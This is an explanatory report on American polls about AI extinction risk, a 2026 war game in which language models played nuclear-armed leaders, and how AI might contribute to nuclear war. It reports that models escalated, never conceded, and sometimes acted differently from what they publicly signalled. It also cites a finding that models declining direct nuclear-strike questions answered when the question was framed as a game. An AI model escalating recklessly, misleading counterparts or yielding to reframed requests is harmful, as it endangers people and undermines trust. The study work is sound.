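Climate change, pandemics and cosmic events had higher shares when people wrote in their own answers than when they chose from a list. This is partly because nearly everyone in the 2024 survey filled all three spaces, while people given a list picked only about two causes on average. The extra answers should have raised AI's share too, but it fell by almost half. Elsey and Moss suggest that some people don't think of AI as a cause of extinction until they see it on a list, and that others think of it but leave it out for fear of looking silly. In both cases, much of AI's share in these rankings depends on the pollster mentioning it.

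AI scores lowest when people can choose only one cause. In an April 2023 poll of 2,444 American adults, Rethink Priorities (2023) estimated that 42% considered nuclear war the most likely cause of extinction, 8% a pandemic and 4% AI. The 4% excludes people who would rank AI second, so some of the other 96% may still take the danger seriously.

The three-choice limit also affects comparisons between political parties. In YouGov's 2025 poll, 18% of Republicans and 12% of Democrats picked AI. But 56% of Democrats picked climate change, compared with 12% of Republicans, so Republicans had more choices left for other dangers. A poll that asked people to rate each danger separately could show whether Republicans fear AI more than Democrats do.

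The public ranks these risks differently from the forecasters in the 2022 tournament, who thought AI more likely than nuclear war to cause extinction. But the superforecasters among them thought nuclear war more likely to kill a tenth of humanity. The public may be thinking of something closer to mass death than extinction, because few people distinguish between a war that kills billions and one that leaves no survivors. Nuclear war is also much easier to picture than an AI catastrophe.

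A list of priorities may reasonably differ from a ranking of risks. *The public is more concerned about AI causing extinction than we thought*, a comment on YouGov's April 2023 results by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, ranks AI and catastrophic pandemics as the world's top problems. 80,000 Hours favours problems that get too little attention, so it expected the public to rank these two lower. But it also disagrees with the public on a factual question, since it considers climate change very unlikely to cause extinction.

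AI already ranked low in 2018, when the Centre for the Governance of AI surveyed 2,000 Americans about 15 global risks. On average, they gave "harmful consequences of AI" a 45% chance, tied with synthetic biology for the lowest. Weapons of mass destruction got 49% and the spread of infectious diseases 50%. Respondents expected weapons of mass destruction to do the most damage and AI the second least, above only a failure to address climate change. The question covered any harmful consequences, however small, so the 45% can't be compared with later estimates of extinction.

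### Concern about AI and concern about extinction

The wording and order of questions don't always affect the results. In early April 2023, YouGov asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were that AI would end the human race, and 46% were very or somewhat concerned. Critics pointed out that the preceding questions had mentioned AI overtaking human intelligence and "profound risks to society and humanity", so YouGov left them out of a second poll of 1,000 people. That poll included AI among nine possible causes of extinction and let people call each one impossible, and 46% were again very or somewhat concerned about AI.

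In the second poll, before naming any cause, YouGov asked how concerned people were about the end of the human race, and 43% were at least somewhat concerned. When it named causes, 46% were concerned about AI ending the human race and 66% about nuclear weapons doing so. Extinction by nuclear weapons is one kind of extinction, so YouGov called this an example of the conjunction fallacy, the error that Tversky and Kahneman's forecasters made about Poland.

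In a poll of 1,000 people, the three-point gap between concern about AI and concern about extinction in general could easily be chance, unlike the 23-point gap for nuclear weapons. YouGov didn't remark on an even larger gap. Only 17% of people weren't concerned about any of the nine causes, so 83% were concerned about at least one, almost twice the share concerned about extinction itself.

But the conjunction rule applies to probabilities, and YouGov had asked about concern. As Rethink Priorities pointed out, a person may say "concerned" because extinction seems likely, because it would be terrible, or because thinking about it makes them anxious. Someone can consistently be calm about humanity ending one day, as other species have, and still be alarmed by nuclear weapons, which people built and could dismantle. The YouGov results also show that people can think a cause of extinction is likely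 without being concerned about it, since 62% thought an act of God at least somewhat likely to end humanity but only 42% were concerned about one.

The order of the questions may explain much of the gap. People answered the general question before they saw any causes, and some may not have been thinking of nuclear war. In an effect psychologists call "unpacking," people often judge a list of specific cases more likely in total than the broad event that includes them, because the list reminds them of possibilities they had overlooked.

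The poll's questions about likelihood come closer to showing a real conjunction fallacy. About 70% of people thought nuclear weapons at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, while 51% thought humanity at least somewhat likely to end within the next thousand years from any cause. The comparison still isn't exact, because the question about nuclear weapons had no time limit and 19% were unsure about the next thousand years. "Unpacking" is therefore a safer name for what YouGov found. To test for the fallacy, a pollster would have to ask how likely extinction is from AI and from any cause by the same date.

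### Three ways to ask about a pause

YouGov also tested the effect of wording in a survey experiment that randomly assigned each person one version of a question about pausing AI development. The pause had been proposed in a March 2023 open letter, in which more than 1,000 technology leaders called for a halt of at least six months in developing certain large AI systems. One version asked only whether people would support a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. Another first described the letter and its fears of "profound risks". The last version added that critics thought the letter overstated the risks and threatened research with enormous benefits.

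| Version of the question | Support a pause | Oppose |
|---|---|---|
| No arguments | 57% | 22% |
| The letter's warning | 61% | 19% |
| The warning and the critics' reply | 60% | 20% |

YouGov reasonably concluded that wording seemed to have little effect. But only about 330 people saw each version, so chance alone could produce a gap of up to about seven points between two groups. The experiment can therefore rule out a very large effect but not a moderate one.

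Support varied more between polls than between versions of the question. YouGov's large poll earlier in April used the same wording as the second version and found 69% support, eight points more. It took place soon after the letter appeared and asked about machine intelligence before asking about a pause. Later that month, Rethink Priorities found 51% support and 25% opposition. Its question referred to "some" technology leaders instead of more than 1,000 and mentioned that others disagreed. Rethink Priorities thought this more neutral wording might explain the lower support, but its sample and answer options were different too. Supporters of a pause outnumbered opponents by at least two to one in every version, so that finding is much firmer than any single percentage.

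### Why polls on AI extinction seem to disagree

Polls on how likely AI is to destroy humanity differ much more. In October 2025, YouGov (2025) surveyed 1,770 American adults for Yahoo and found that 53% considered it likely. Eight months later, Jain (2026) reported in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* that 27% of 3,008 registered voters thought so, based on a poll for the American magazine The Argument.

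| Poll | What people judged | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | Extinction from AI within 10 years | 9% at least "moderately likely" |
| Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | Extinction from AI within 50 years | 22% at least "moderately likely" |
| YouGov, April 2023 | AI ending humanity, no time limit | 44% at least "somewhat likely" |
| Rethink Priorities, June 2023 | Percentage chance of extinction from AI by 2100 | Median 15%, mean 26%, commonest answer about 1% |
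| YouGov, October 2025 | AI destroying humanity "at some point in the future" | 53% very or somewhat likely |
| Jain, June 2026 | Humanity going extinct because of AI | 27% likely |

In the June 2023 poll, the most common estimate of the chance of extinction was 1%, the median was 15% and the mean was 26%. Ten people who answered 0%, 1%, 1%, 1%, 10%, 20%, 30%, 50%, 60% and 90% would produce the same three figures. A journalist could therefore accurately report either that the average American sees a one-in-four chance of extinction or that the most common estimate is one in a hundred. Rethink Priorities recommends showing the whole spread of answers and warns that people who give a percentage may not have a firm grasp of what it implies.

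The same ten people can also produce very different results on a verbal scale. If they call an event "likely" only when they put its chance above 50%, two of them will call extinction likely. If they call any chance of 20% or more at least "somewhat likely", five will call extinction at least somewhat likely. The share rises from 20% to 50% although nobody has changed their mind. This could account for much of the gap between the 27% and the 53%.

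The answer options in YouGov's 2025 survey probably raised the share of people who said AI was likely to destroy humanity. People could choose very likely, somewhat likely, not very likely or not likely at all, but had no "unsure" option. In the previous question, on whether AI would be good or bad for humanity, 13% said they were unsure and 47% expected a mostly negative effect. So at least 6% of people said AI was likely to destroy humanity but did not say its effect would be mostly negative.

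Between 60% and 64% of people also called each of four other predictions about AI likely. Two of these were that AI will never surpass human intelligence (61%) and that it will become so intellectually advanced that humans can't control it (63%). At least 24% must have called both likely, although the two are hard to reconcile. Many people seem to use "somewhat likely" for anything they can't rule out. Of the 53% who expected AI to destroy humanity, fewer than half chose "very likely".

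Answers also depend on the time period in the question. In Rethink Priorities' April 2023 poll, 9% thought extinction from AI was at least moderately likely within 10 years, and 22% within 50 years. YouGov set no deadline in its poll that month and found 44%. Someone could think extinction from AI very unlikely this century but likely over the next 10,000 years. The two pollsters also used different scales. People who saw a small chance could tell Rethink Priorities that extinction was "slightly likely", which didn't count towards the 9% or the 22%.

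Conditions in a question can have a similar effect. The Future of Life Institute (2025), the campaign group that organised the pause letter, found that half of Americans thought it very likely that advanced AI would cause significant harm to humanity "if developed without proper safeguards", while 20% told YouGov that AI was very likely to destroy humanity. These results aren't directly comparable, because significant harm is much less than destruction, and someone who expects good safeguards can still agree that AI would be dangerous without them.

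The samples also differed. The Argument polled registered voters, who tend to be older than other adults, and older Americans are less likely to expect extinction from AI. That may have lowered its figure somewhat, though probably not by 26 points. "Destroy humanity" is also vaguer than "go extinct", and could include the collapse of civilisation. Because the polls differed in so many ways, the fall from 53% to 27% is no evidence that Americans became less afraid between October 2025 and June 2026. Showing that would require asking similar samples the same question.

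### Belief without political weight

Believing that AI may end humanity seldom makes people treat it as a political priority. In The Argument's poll, only 6% of voters named AI as one of their top two issues, though 27% thought extinction from AI was likely. Jain reports that 25% of voters thought extinction likely but did not put AI in their top two, which leaves only about 2% of all voters who thought it likely and did.

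About 7% of the voters who expected extinction ranked AI among their top two issues (2 out of 27), compared with about 5% of all other voters (4 out of 73). The percentages are rounded, so the true difference could be zero. In these figures, ranking AI as a top issue seems almost unrelated to expecting extinction.

The poll doesn't show that these voters "don't care", despite the title of Jain's article. A voter who can pick only two issues may care a lot about AI and still choose prices and health care. Some may think extinction is far off or that politicians can't prevent it. Others may have said "likely" without much thought or conviction. Jain's explanation is that the danger stays theoretical until people see AI affecting their lives.

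In June 2023, Rethink Priorities estimated that 68% of Americans worried only a little or not at all in their daily lives about the negative effects of AI, although 59% agreed with the CAIS statement. In its April poll, people's views on whether AI would do more harm than good were more closely related to how much they worried than their beliefs about extinction were. Job loss is easier to imagine than extinction, and people may feel they can do something about it.

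Americans also express much more concern about other effects of technology than about human extinction. In February and March 2026, YouGov found that 41% were at least somewhat concerned that a technology would end the human race, while 84% were concerned about technology's effects on misinformation, 83% about its effects on personal privacy, and 79% about its effects on children's development.

AI is becoming more important to voters, largely for economic reasons. Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollsters Find* reports that AI ranked 29th of 39 issues in 2026 but had risen in importance more than any other. Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026), a slide deck from an American polling firm, argues that voters see AI and the cost of living as one threat. It found that 79% worried that the government had no plan for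 losing whole industries to AI.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) argues that campaigners will not build the public movement needed to win stronger AI policy by warning directly about existential risk. The weak link between belief and salience fits that argument, but polls like these can't show how people would respond to a different message.

AI risk could also suddenly become more important to voters. Jain compares AI with abortion. Polls had shown that ending the constitutional right to abortion in the United States would be unpopular, but how much it would hurt Republicans became clear only after the Supreme Court ended it in 2022. A disaster caused by AI might have a similar effect on voters who now call extinction likely but vote on other issues.

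The construction of data centres, which house the computers AI runs on, has already changed opinion in this way on a smaller scale. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports two surveys of about 1,300 American adults each, most of whom took part in both. Between February–March and June–July 2026, opposition to new data centres in people's own area rose from 49% to 61%, while the share who expected AI to have a negative effect on the country went from 42% to 39%, a change small enough to be chance.

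## The 2026 war game in which AI models used nuclear weapons

Americans rank nuclear war far above AI as a likely cause of human extinction. A widely reported study published in February 2026, *AI Arms and Influence*, examined the two together. In it, Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, had three AI language models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in a series of simulated crises. Many news reports led with the claim that the models used nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. That is roughly right, but some headlines misreported it as how often AI models choose nuclear weapons, which is a much smaller number.

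### How the game worked

The players were GPT-5.2 from OpenAI, Claude Sonnet 4 from Anthropic and Gemini 3 Flash from Google. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself. The 21 games lasted 329 turns in total.

The two fictional countries resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. State Alpha had more nuclear warheads than State Beta (1,944 to 347) but fewer army divisions (16 to 140). Payne described Alpha's leader to the models as cautious and Beta's as unpredictable and highly risk-tolerant.

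Each turn had three phases. In the reflection phase, each model assessed the situation, its opponent's credibility and its own ability to predict events. It then forecast the opponent's next move. In the last phase, it chose a public signal of what it would do and a private action, which didn't have to match the signal. Both sides moved at the same time. Each could see what the other had announced and done over the last five turns, and major betrayals stayed on the record for longer.

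Each model chose its action from 30 options, which Payne adapted from the "escalation ladder" of the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn. Each option had a value that the models couldn't see, from −95 for complete surrender to 1000 for a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres. All-out conventional war had a value of 100. At 125, a country announced that it was considering using nuclear weapons. At 450, it fired a tactical nuclear weapon, a type meant for military targets on the battlefield. At 850, it threatened the enemy's major cities.

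After each turn, the country that had chosen the higher rung gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a lead of five points won the game. Payne also built in accidents. Whenever a model chose a rung at 125 or above, there was a 5–15% chance that the program would raise its choice by one to three rungs. Only the player whose move had changed knew that it was an accident.

### Results by model and by rung

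Each model filled 14 of the 42 playing positions, counting both sides of its game against itself. Payne reports percentages, which convert into these whole numbers:

| Level reached | Claude (of 14) | Gemini (of 14) | GPT-5.2 (of 14) | All players (of 42) | Games with at least one player at this level (of 21) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling (125+) | 14 | 14 | 13 | 41 | 21 |
| Tactical nuclear use (450+) | 12 | 11 | 9 | 32 | 20 |
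| Strategic nuclear threat (850+) | 9 | 4 | 5 | 18 | 16 |
| Strategic nuclear war (1000) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |

Claude won eight of its 12 games against other models, GPT-5.2 won six and Gemini four. Claude did what it had announced 84% of the time on the lower rungs, but on the nuclear rungs it usually went further than it had announced. It never went above 850. Gemini's actions matched its signals only half the time, and it was the only model to choose all-out nuclear war deliberately. GPT-5.2 reached 1000 twice, but both times it had chosen a lower rung and an accident raised its move to 1000.

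No model picked any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. The mildest move any model made was to return all forces to their pre-crisis positions, which happened 45 times, about 7% of all choices. The accidents occurred in 18 of the 21 games, and no model told its opponent that an escalation had been unintended, although the instructions prompted them to consider it.

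### The deadline effect

Nine games had no deadline beyond a general limit of 40 turns. In these, allies were watching to see whether a country would back down, or a rising power was challenging a declining one. The other 12 games had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, and the country that held more territory at the deadline won. In those games, the two countries competed for rare minerals, feared a nuclear first strike, faced the overthrow of their governments, or confronted each other over a vital piece of land.

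Deadlines affected GPT-5.2 far more than the other two models. In games without a deadline, it reached 450 in only one of its six positions and lost all four games against other models. When there was a deadline, it reached 450 in all eight positions and won six of the games. Claude beat GPT-5.2 in all three of their games without a deadline but lost all three with one.

The change could be sudden, as in one game between GPT-5.2 and Gemini. GPT-5.2 mostly held back for 18 turns, and on the 18th it made a nuclear threat but launched only a conventional assault. Gemini had predicted a conventional offensive, but on the 19th turn, one before the deadline, GPT-5.2 chose several tactical nuclear strikes (725), which it described as "strictly limited to military targets in the disputed theater". An accident then turned the strikes into an attack on cities.

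Payne suspects that GPT-5.2's restraint comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model for answers people rate highly. He accepts that nobody outside OpenAI can prove this. If he is right, the training made GPT-5.2 slower to escalate but did not rule escalation out.

The scenarios with deadlines also had higher stakes, so the games can't fully separate the effect of time pressure from the effect of stakes, as Payne acknowledges. The contest over minerals comes closest to separating them, because it threatened nobody's survival, and GPT-5.2 still reached 450 in both of its games there. Either way, a test using only the open-ended scenarios would have made GPT-5.2 look much safer than it was under deadlines.

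### What the 95% counts

Payne's paper gives 95% as the figure for two different things. In one passage, both sides used nuclear signalling in 95% of games, and crossing the tactical threshold was "less common". In a later passage, tactical nuclear weapons were used in 95% of games, and 76% of games reached strategic nuclear threats. There were 21 games, so 95% is 20 games and 76% is 16.

Both passages can be right, because tactical use was "less common" than signalling among players but still occurred in 95% of games. Of the 42 players, 41 signalled and 32 reached 450. A game counts if either side reaches 450, so those 32 players account for 20 games, with both sides reaching it in 12 and only one side in the other eight. The one game without tactical use was GPT-5.2 against itself, which ran for 40 turns without either side going above 125. It was probably also the one game in which only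 one side signalled, which would explain why the two percentages are the same.

The rate is much lower per choice than per game. The forum post *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* notes that even the most aggressive model reached 450 or above in no more than 11% of its actions. An average game contained about 31 choices (329 turns, two players, 21 games). If each choice had an independent 10% chance of reaching 450, about 96% of games would include at least one such choice (1 − 0.9³¹). The real choices weren't independent, but the calculation shows how a fairly rare choice can occur in nearly every game.

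The count of twenty may also overstate how many games included a deliberate nuclear strike. The tactical category covers every rung from 450 upwards, including 850 and 950, which are threats. Payne notes three cases in which a player made such a threat when nobody had yet used a nuclear weapon. Even if no strike followed, the game would count as tactical use. The totals also include accidents, and an accident could push a player from a nuclear threat at 350 to a strike at 450.

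### From the paper to the headlines

Payne published his own account, *Shall we play a game?* (2026), on 17 February. It says that models used tactical nuclear weapons in almost all games and that three-quarters of games reached strategic threats, both of which match the paper. The university's press release, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), is more confusing. Its headline applies the 95% figure to signalling, and the release describes tactical use as less common, but it then quotes Payne as saying that tactical use occurred in 95% of games. It doesn't explain that one comparison is about players and the other about games.

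The release is dated 27 February, after much of the press coverage, although the blog post *Did Kenneth Payne's nuclear AI study fuel a credibility crisis for Anthropic?* argues that the university first published it on the 24th. By then or soon after, the number had taken several forms:

- Tom's Hardware's *AI chatbots used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of AI war games* got it right. It gave the count as 20 of 21 matches and explained that two of the three all-out strikes were accidents.
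- Tom's Guide's *We're doomed* put "AIs launch nukes 95% of the time" in its headline, which sounds like a rate per decision.
- Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) reported that all the models used tactical weapons repeatedly in nearly all simulations. GPT-5.2 reached that level in nine of its 14 positions.
- Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows* gave about 75% for tactical use and about half for strategic threats. These are close to the shares of players (76% and 43%), so the reporter may have averaged the three models' results. The article also states that no model chose all-out war, but Gemini did once.
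- The OECD's *AI Models Consistently Escalate to Nuclear War in Simulated Military Scenarios* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, has a title that many readers will take to mean all-out war. That happened in three games, and a model chose it in one.

TechSpot wrongly reported that the models chose actions that went beyond their own reasoning in 86% of games. These escalations were accidents in which Payne's program had changed the models' moves.

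In his own account, Payne wrongly wrote that opponents backed down only 25% of the time after a model used tactical nuclear weapons, and Axios repeated the error. In the paper, the 25% covers all 268 nuclear-level actions that had an observable response, including announcements. For tactical use, the paper gives 18% in one place and 14% (4 of 28) in another. Either figure makes nuclear weapons look even less effective at forcing an opponent to retreat.

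### How much the rules explain

A player in this game gained territory by choosing a higher rung than its opponent, and the game did not reward keeping the peace. The blog post *Trigger-Happy AI?* concludes that the models were simply following the rules of a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. This is a good explanation of why no model ever made a concession, since a player who wanted to win had little reason to make one. Payne, however, finds the absence of concessions "somewhat alarming" and wonders whether training has left models unable to give in.

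One rule made the first use of nuclear weapons especially valuable. A threat to destroy cities gained its full amount of territory only after one side had used a nuclear weapon, by reaching 450. Before that, it gained no more than an ordinary nuclear threat at 350.

Some of the instructions also encouraged escalation. In the first-strike scenario, Payne told the models that hesitation meant annihilation and that success required "decisive nuclear action". In the scenario about a government's overthrow, he told them that the nuclear taboo existed for good reason but that "all options must be considered". Such instructions very likely had some effect.

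The rules don't explain the differences between models, though. In the scenario about allies, Claude and Gemini reached 850 in a 16-turn game, while two copies of GPT-5.2 stayed at or below 125 for 40 turns. The study is fairly good evidence that models can behave very differently in the same crisis.

The war game is weaker evidence about how models compare with people. Payne concludes that the nuclear taboo, the norm that has kept countries from using nuclear weapons since 1945, does little to restrain these models. But no people played under the same rules, and human players who know that nobody will die might also use nuclear weapons to avoid losing. People's views on nuclear strikes also depend on how researchers present the choice, as the survey experiment about a fictional war with Iran showed.

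Twenty-one games is also a small sample. If the games had been drawn at random from the crises that such models might play, a result of 20 out of 21 would be compatible with a true rate from about 76% to almost 100%. But Payne chose the scenarios, and different ones might have produced a rate outside that range. The models are out of date too, as Claude Sonnet 4 already had a successor when the study appeared.

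Panda and Reddie (2026), who both study war games, offer another reason to expect escalation in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*. They note that the best-known books on nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve, while much less has been written about how to back down or accept defeat. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on enemies believing them. Officials discuss their doubts in private, so AI companies can't train models on those discussions. The explanation is plausible, but Panda and Reddie admit that it is uncertain, and it doesn't explain why GPT-5.2 was so restrained without a deadline.

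They object mainly to treating such games as evidence about human wars. Military planners use war games to learn how people think under pressure, but a game between language models provides data only about language models. Payne hopes that AI simulations will eventually help test theories of deterrence, but he agrees that researchers must first establish where the models' reasoning differs from people's.

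### Earlier and later war games

Researchers had seen similar behaviour before. According to Axios, a Stanford University group ran war games in 2024 with earlier versions of ChatGPT and Claude and with Meta's Llama 2. The models tended to escalate and sometimes used nuclear weapons. Another 2024 study, by Max Lamparth and colleagues, compared language models with 214 national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. Payne's study has no such human comparison. According to Payne, the models in the Lamparth study were significantly more aggressive than the experts and very sensitive to how the researchers framed the scenario. Payne's contribution was to let models play many turns against each other, so that they could build reputations and exploit them.

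In RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, the researcher Leo Keay describes later simulations of more realistic conflicts, including a war over Taiwan in 2030. Keay gave a model military doctrine and historical cases, made it weigh escalation against restraint, and ran the process hundreds of times. Countries tended to use nuclear weapons when they were about to lose a conventional war, but that use usually stayed limited, and stalemates were more common than clear victories. Almost everything about the set-up differed from Payne's, so this isn't a replication, but it does suggest that his scoring partly explains why all but one or two of his games ended in decisive wins.

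*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) isolates the effect of the language of the instructions. Nine models receive the same history of nine rounds and choose a move in the tenth, so any difference in that move comes from the language. The rules always make a nuclear launch the best move for winning. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) extends AI model testing to arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons.

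### Players and advisers

Payne worries that language models already advise the people who plan strategy and will do so more as they improve. As examples, he mentions in the paper choosing targets, judging how far a conflict might escalate and communicating with the enemy in a crisis. He isn't worried that a government will let a chatbot launch missiles. "No one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos," he told Axios.

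His games test this only indirectly, because the models played national leaders, not advisers. An adviser could set out several options, warn of the dangers or decline to recommend a strike. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* found that several models, Claude Sonnet in particular, refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike. All nine models took part when the researchers presented the same decision as a move in an academic game. A model's behaviour as a player may therefore be a poor guide to the advice it would give a general.

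Bad advice from an AI model is also dangerous only if someone acts on it, so a threat model should include an estimate of how often officers and leaders would do so. That rate depends partly on automation bias. To measure the rate, researchers would have to give the models' advice to human players and see how often they followed it.

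## How experts think AI could contribute to nuclear war

Specialists mostly worry about what people might do. Officers might believe a false warning, leaders might trust a machine's advice too much or have no time to question it, and governments might fear that an enemy will use AI to find their hidden weapons. In films, by contrast, the machine launches the missiles itself. The supercomputer in *WarGames* mistakes a simulated nuclear war for a real one, and Skynet, the AI system in *The Terminator*, attacks humanity so that nobody can switch it off. Journalists often use the same images. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine*, for example, invokes *WarGames*.

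### A machine that can launch

The Soviet Union came close to building a machine that could launch nuclear weapons without a human decision. Its Dead Hand system used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to detect a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one and had no working link to the leadership, it would pass launch authority to a lower-level official in a protected bunker, who would decide whether to launch.

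AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), a guest commentary, argues that no government is likely to go further, because political leaders will not give up the most important decision of their lives, and autocrats are even less willing to share power. Nobody has data from a real nuclear war to train a system on, and enemies could try to fool it with false inputs. The commentary cites a review of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, none of which concerned nuclear decisions. That is useful evidence, though a secret project would not appear in published requests.

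The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), a report on a workshop of 30 specialists, notes that the United States, Britain, France and China have all said that people should keep control of nuclear weapons. Russia has not, although there are signs that its officials hold similar views. An American law also protects the principle that people must act to carry out a president's nuclear orders, but the passage quoted in the report does not mention the warnings and advice on which a president would base those orders.

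A leader might still see an advantage in automation. Threats to use nuclear weapons against another nuclear power are hard to believe because carrying them out would invite destruction in return. That prospect wouldn't stop a computer programmed to launch. In *Delegating Destruction*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) compare automation to throwing the steering wheel out of the car in a game of chicken. They tested the idea in three survey experiments with preregistered hypotheses.

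Participants read a scenario set in 2030 in which Russia had invaded Estonia, a NATO member, and Vladimir Putin threatened to use at least one nuclear weapon against Britain and other European countries if NATO attacked his forces with missiles or aircraft. In one version Putin kept control of the weapons, and in the other AI would launch them automatically if Russian sensors detected a NATO attack. Each citizen read one version, while the 117 participating members of Parliament (MPs) read both in random order.

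| What automation changed | 800 citizens, 2023 | About 1,060 citizens, 2024 | 117 MPs, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged chance that Russia would carry out its threat | 12 points higher | Higher | No change (about 39%) |
| Support for British military action | Lower | No significant change | 9 points lower |
| Judged chance of an accidental launch | 13 points higher | Higher | No significant change |

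The public found the automated threat more credible and more likely to cause an accident. MPs did not, but they were more willing to back down when the threat was automated. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates when a computer was in charge, or thought an automated threat would make a retreat easier to justify to voters. Another possibility is that reading both versions drew MPs' attention to the difference between them.

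Wording may have mattered too. The first survey stated that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. The second left this out, and the effect on support for military action was no longer statistically significant.

All participants also read that British and American intelligence agencies had confirmed the threat. A real government could bluff, and other governments would struggle to tell. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026), Schwartz and Horowitz call the effects "meaningful but modest" and expect most leaders not to automate nuclear launch. But one leader, perhaps while losing a conventional war, might do it anyway, and a false alarm could then start a nuclear war without anyone deciding to launch.

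### False alarms

On 26 September 1983, the Soviet early-warning system indicated that several American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly suspected a malfunction and did not report an attack to his superiors, which may have prevented a nuclear war.

For a false alarm to start a war, the system must misidentify something harmless as an attack, the officers on duty must pass the warning on, and a leader must order a strike before other evidence contradicts the warning. Petrov did not pass the warning on, but even if he had, Soviet leaders might have doubted it.

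*Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) notes that existing early-warning systems already use semi-automated technology to detect and track possible launches, and that AI could improve how they process, verify and present information. The specialists at the 2025 workshop considered this fairly safe as long as the software followed fixed rules, and they were even less worried about using AI for maintenance and logistics. They worried more about generative AI, which could add false information, and about any output that people would have to act on before they could check it.

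Most alarms from even a very accurate warning system would be false, because real attacks are so rare. Suppose an attack comes on one day in a million, and the system detects every attack but gives a false alarm on one day in 10,000. Only about one alarm in a hundred would then be real. This gives an officer good reason to doubt a sudden warning in peacetime. During a crisis, an attack is more likely, so the same alarm is more likely to be real and a false alarm is harder to catch.

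Better software could reduce the number of false alarms, but people tend to check a reliable system less carefully. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review which found more automation bias when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. If a new system gave half as many false alarms but people were three times as likely to act on each one, the risk of acting on a false alarm would rise by half.

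AI can also fail in ways that are hard to foresee. A model trained on past data may misjudge a situation unlike any in that data, and an enemy could corrupt the data or feed the model misleading signals. The wording and color of an alert can affect how people interpret it. The Federation of American Scientists contrasts a green box reading "missile fueling identified" with a flashing red one reading "missile launch preparation detected". Both could describe the same satellite image, but the second makes an attack seem much more imminent.

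### Advice trusted too far

AI could also mislead leaders when no alarm has sounded. It might infer an enemy's intentions from troop movements, estimate the risk of an attack or list military options. Such advice could cause a war only if it was badly wrong, the staff missed the error and the leader acted on it. AI Frontiers doubts the last step, because leaders who trust their own judgement would not blindly follow a machine. But if the advice shapes what leaders believe about the enemy, they may act on it while feeling that they are using their own judgement.

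A small experiment modelled on Petrov's alarm tested how 113 people responded to such advice. The participants worked through five imaginary crises between the United States and North Korea. In each, they saw 25 warning indicators and had one minute and 45 seconds to decide whether to launch a nuclear strike before North Korea did. Some also received a risk assessment that they believed came from an AI system. After each of the first four crises, participants learned whether North Korea had launched. In the fifth, the indicators looked fairly safe, but the assessment gave a 67% chance of a North Korean launch and recommended striking first.

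| Experience before the fifth crisis | Launched a nuclear strike |
|---|---|
| No AI advice at any point | 8.8% |
| AI advice, with one obvious failure | 9.1% |
| AI advice, reliable every time | 31.4% |

Four good experiences with the AI more than tripled the launch rate, and one bad experience removed the effect. However, the groups were small. The percentages correspond to 3 of 34 people, 4 of 44 and 11 of 35, so a few different decisions would have changed the result considerably. Two-thirds of the participants had no relevant expertise. No group received the same advice from a human expert, so some of the effect may have been ordinary trust in an adviser with a good record.

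Military training may reduce automation bias. Kahn and colleagues gave 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. The cadets then received advice, which was sometimes wrong, from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 civilians from nine countries who did the same task, all aged 25 or under and with some university education.

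In rounds where participants could check the answer by eye, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of all trials with AI advice, and civilians did so in 9.0%. Counting only the trials where the AI was wrong, cadets followed it about 8% of the time and civilians about 18%, after adjustment for age, sex, skill at the task and background in AI. Cadets changed their answers almost twice as often when they read that the AI had been extensively tested as when they read that testing was still under way.

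Cadets and civilians each rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, although this figure seems to include people whose first answer was already right. Ignoring a machine can also be deadly. In 1988 the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner that, according to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified as civilian.

The cadets' advantage may not come entirely from their training. The civilians took part in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after AI chatbots had become familiar. The task was also much easier to check than a nuclear warning, because a cadet who doubted the AI could look at the wings again, while a general may have no independent view of the missiles. Senior officers might behave differently from cadets because they are older and had a different education.

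Some researchers think advice from AI could make nuclear crises safer. Leo Keay argues in his RUSI article that its main use is to explore how a war might escalate, not to predict what an enemy will do. Nuclear strategists have only a few real crises to learn from, and AI could simulate a huge number of imaginary ones and expose weak assumptions before a crisis begins. This avoids much of the danger because there is time to check the results. The danger returns if officers later treat the simulations as evidence about a real enemy, or if they rely in a real crisis on a model trained on invented ones.

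### Less time to decide

Nuclear command systems have traditionally given leaders roughly 15 to 30 minutes to verify an attack and choose a response, according to AI Frontiers. Some newer weapons, which use AI for navigation and control, could cut that time to less than ten minutes. Boost-glide missiles don't fly much faster than ballistic missiles, but they can steer around sensors, so defenders detect them later.

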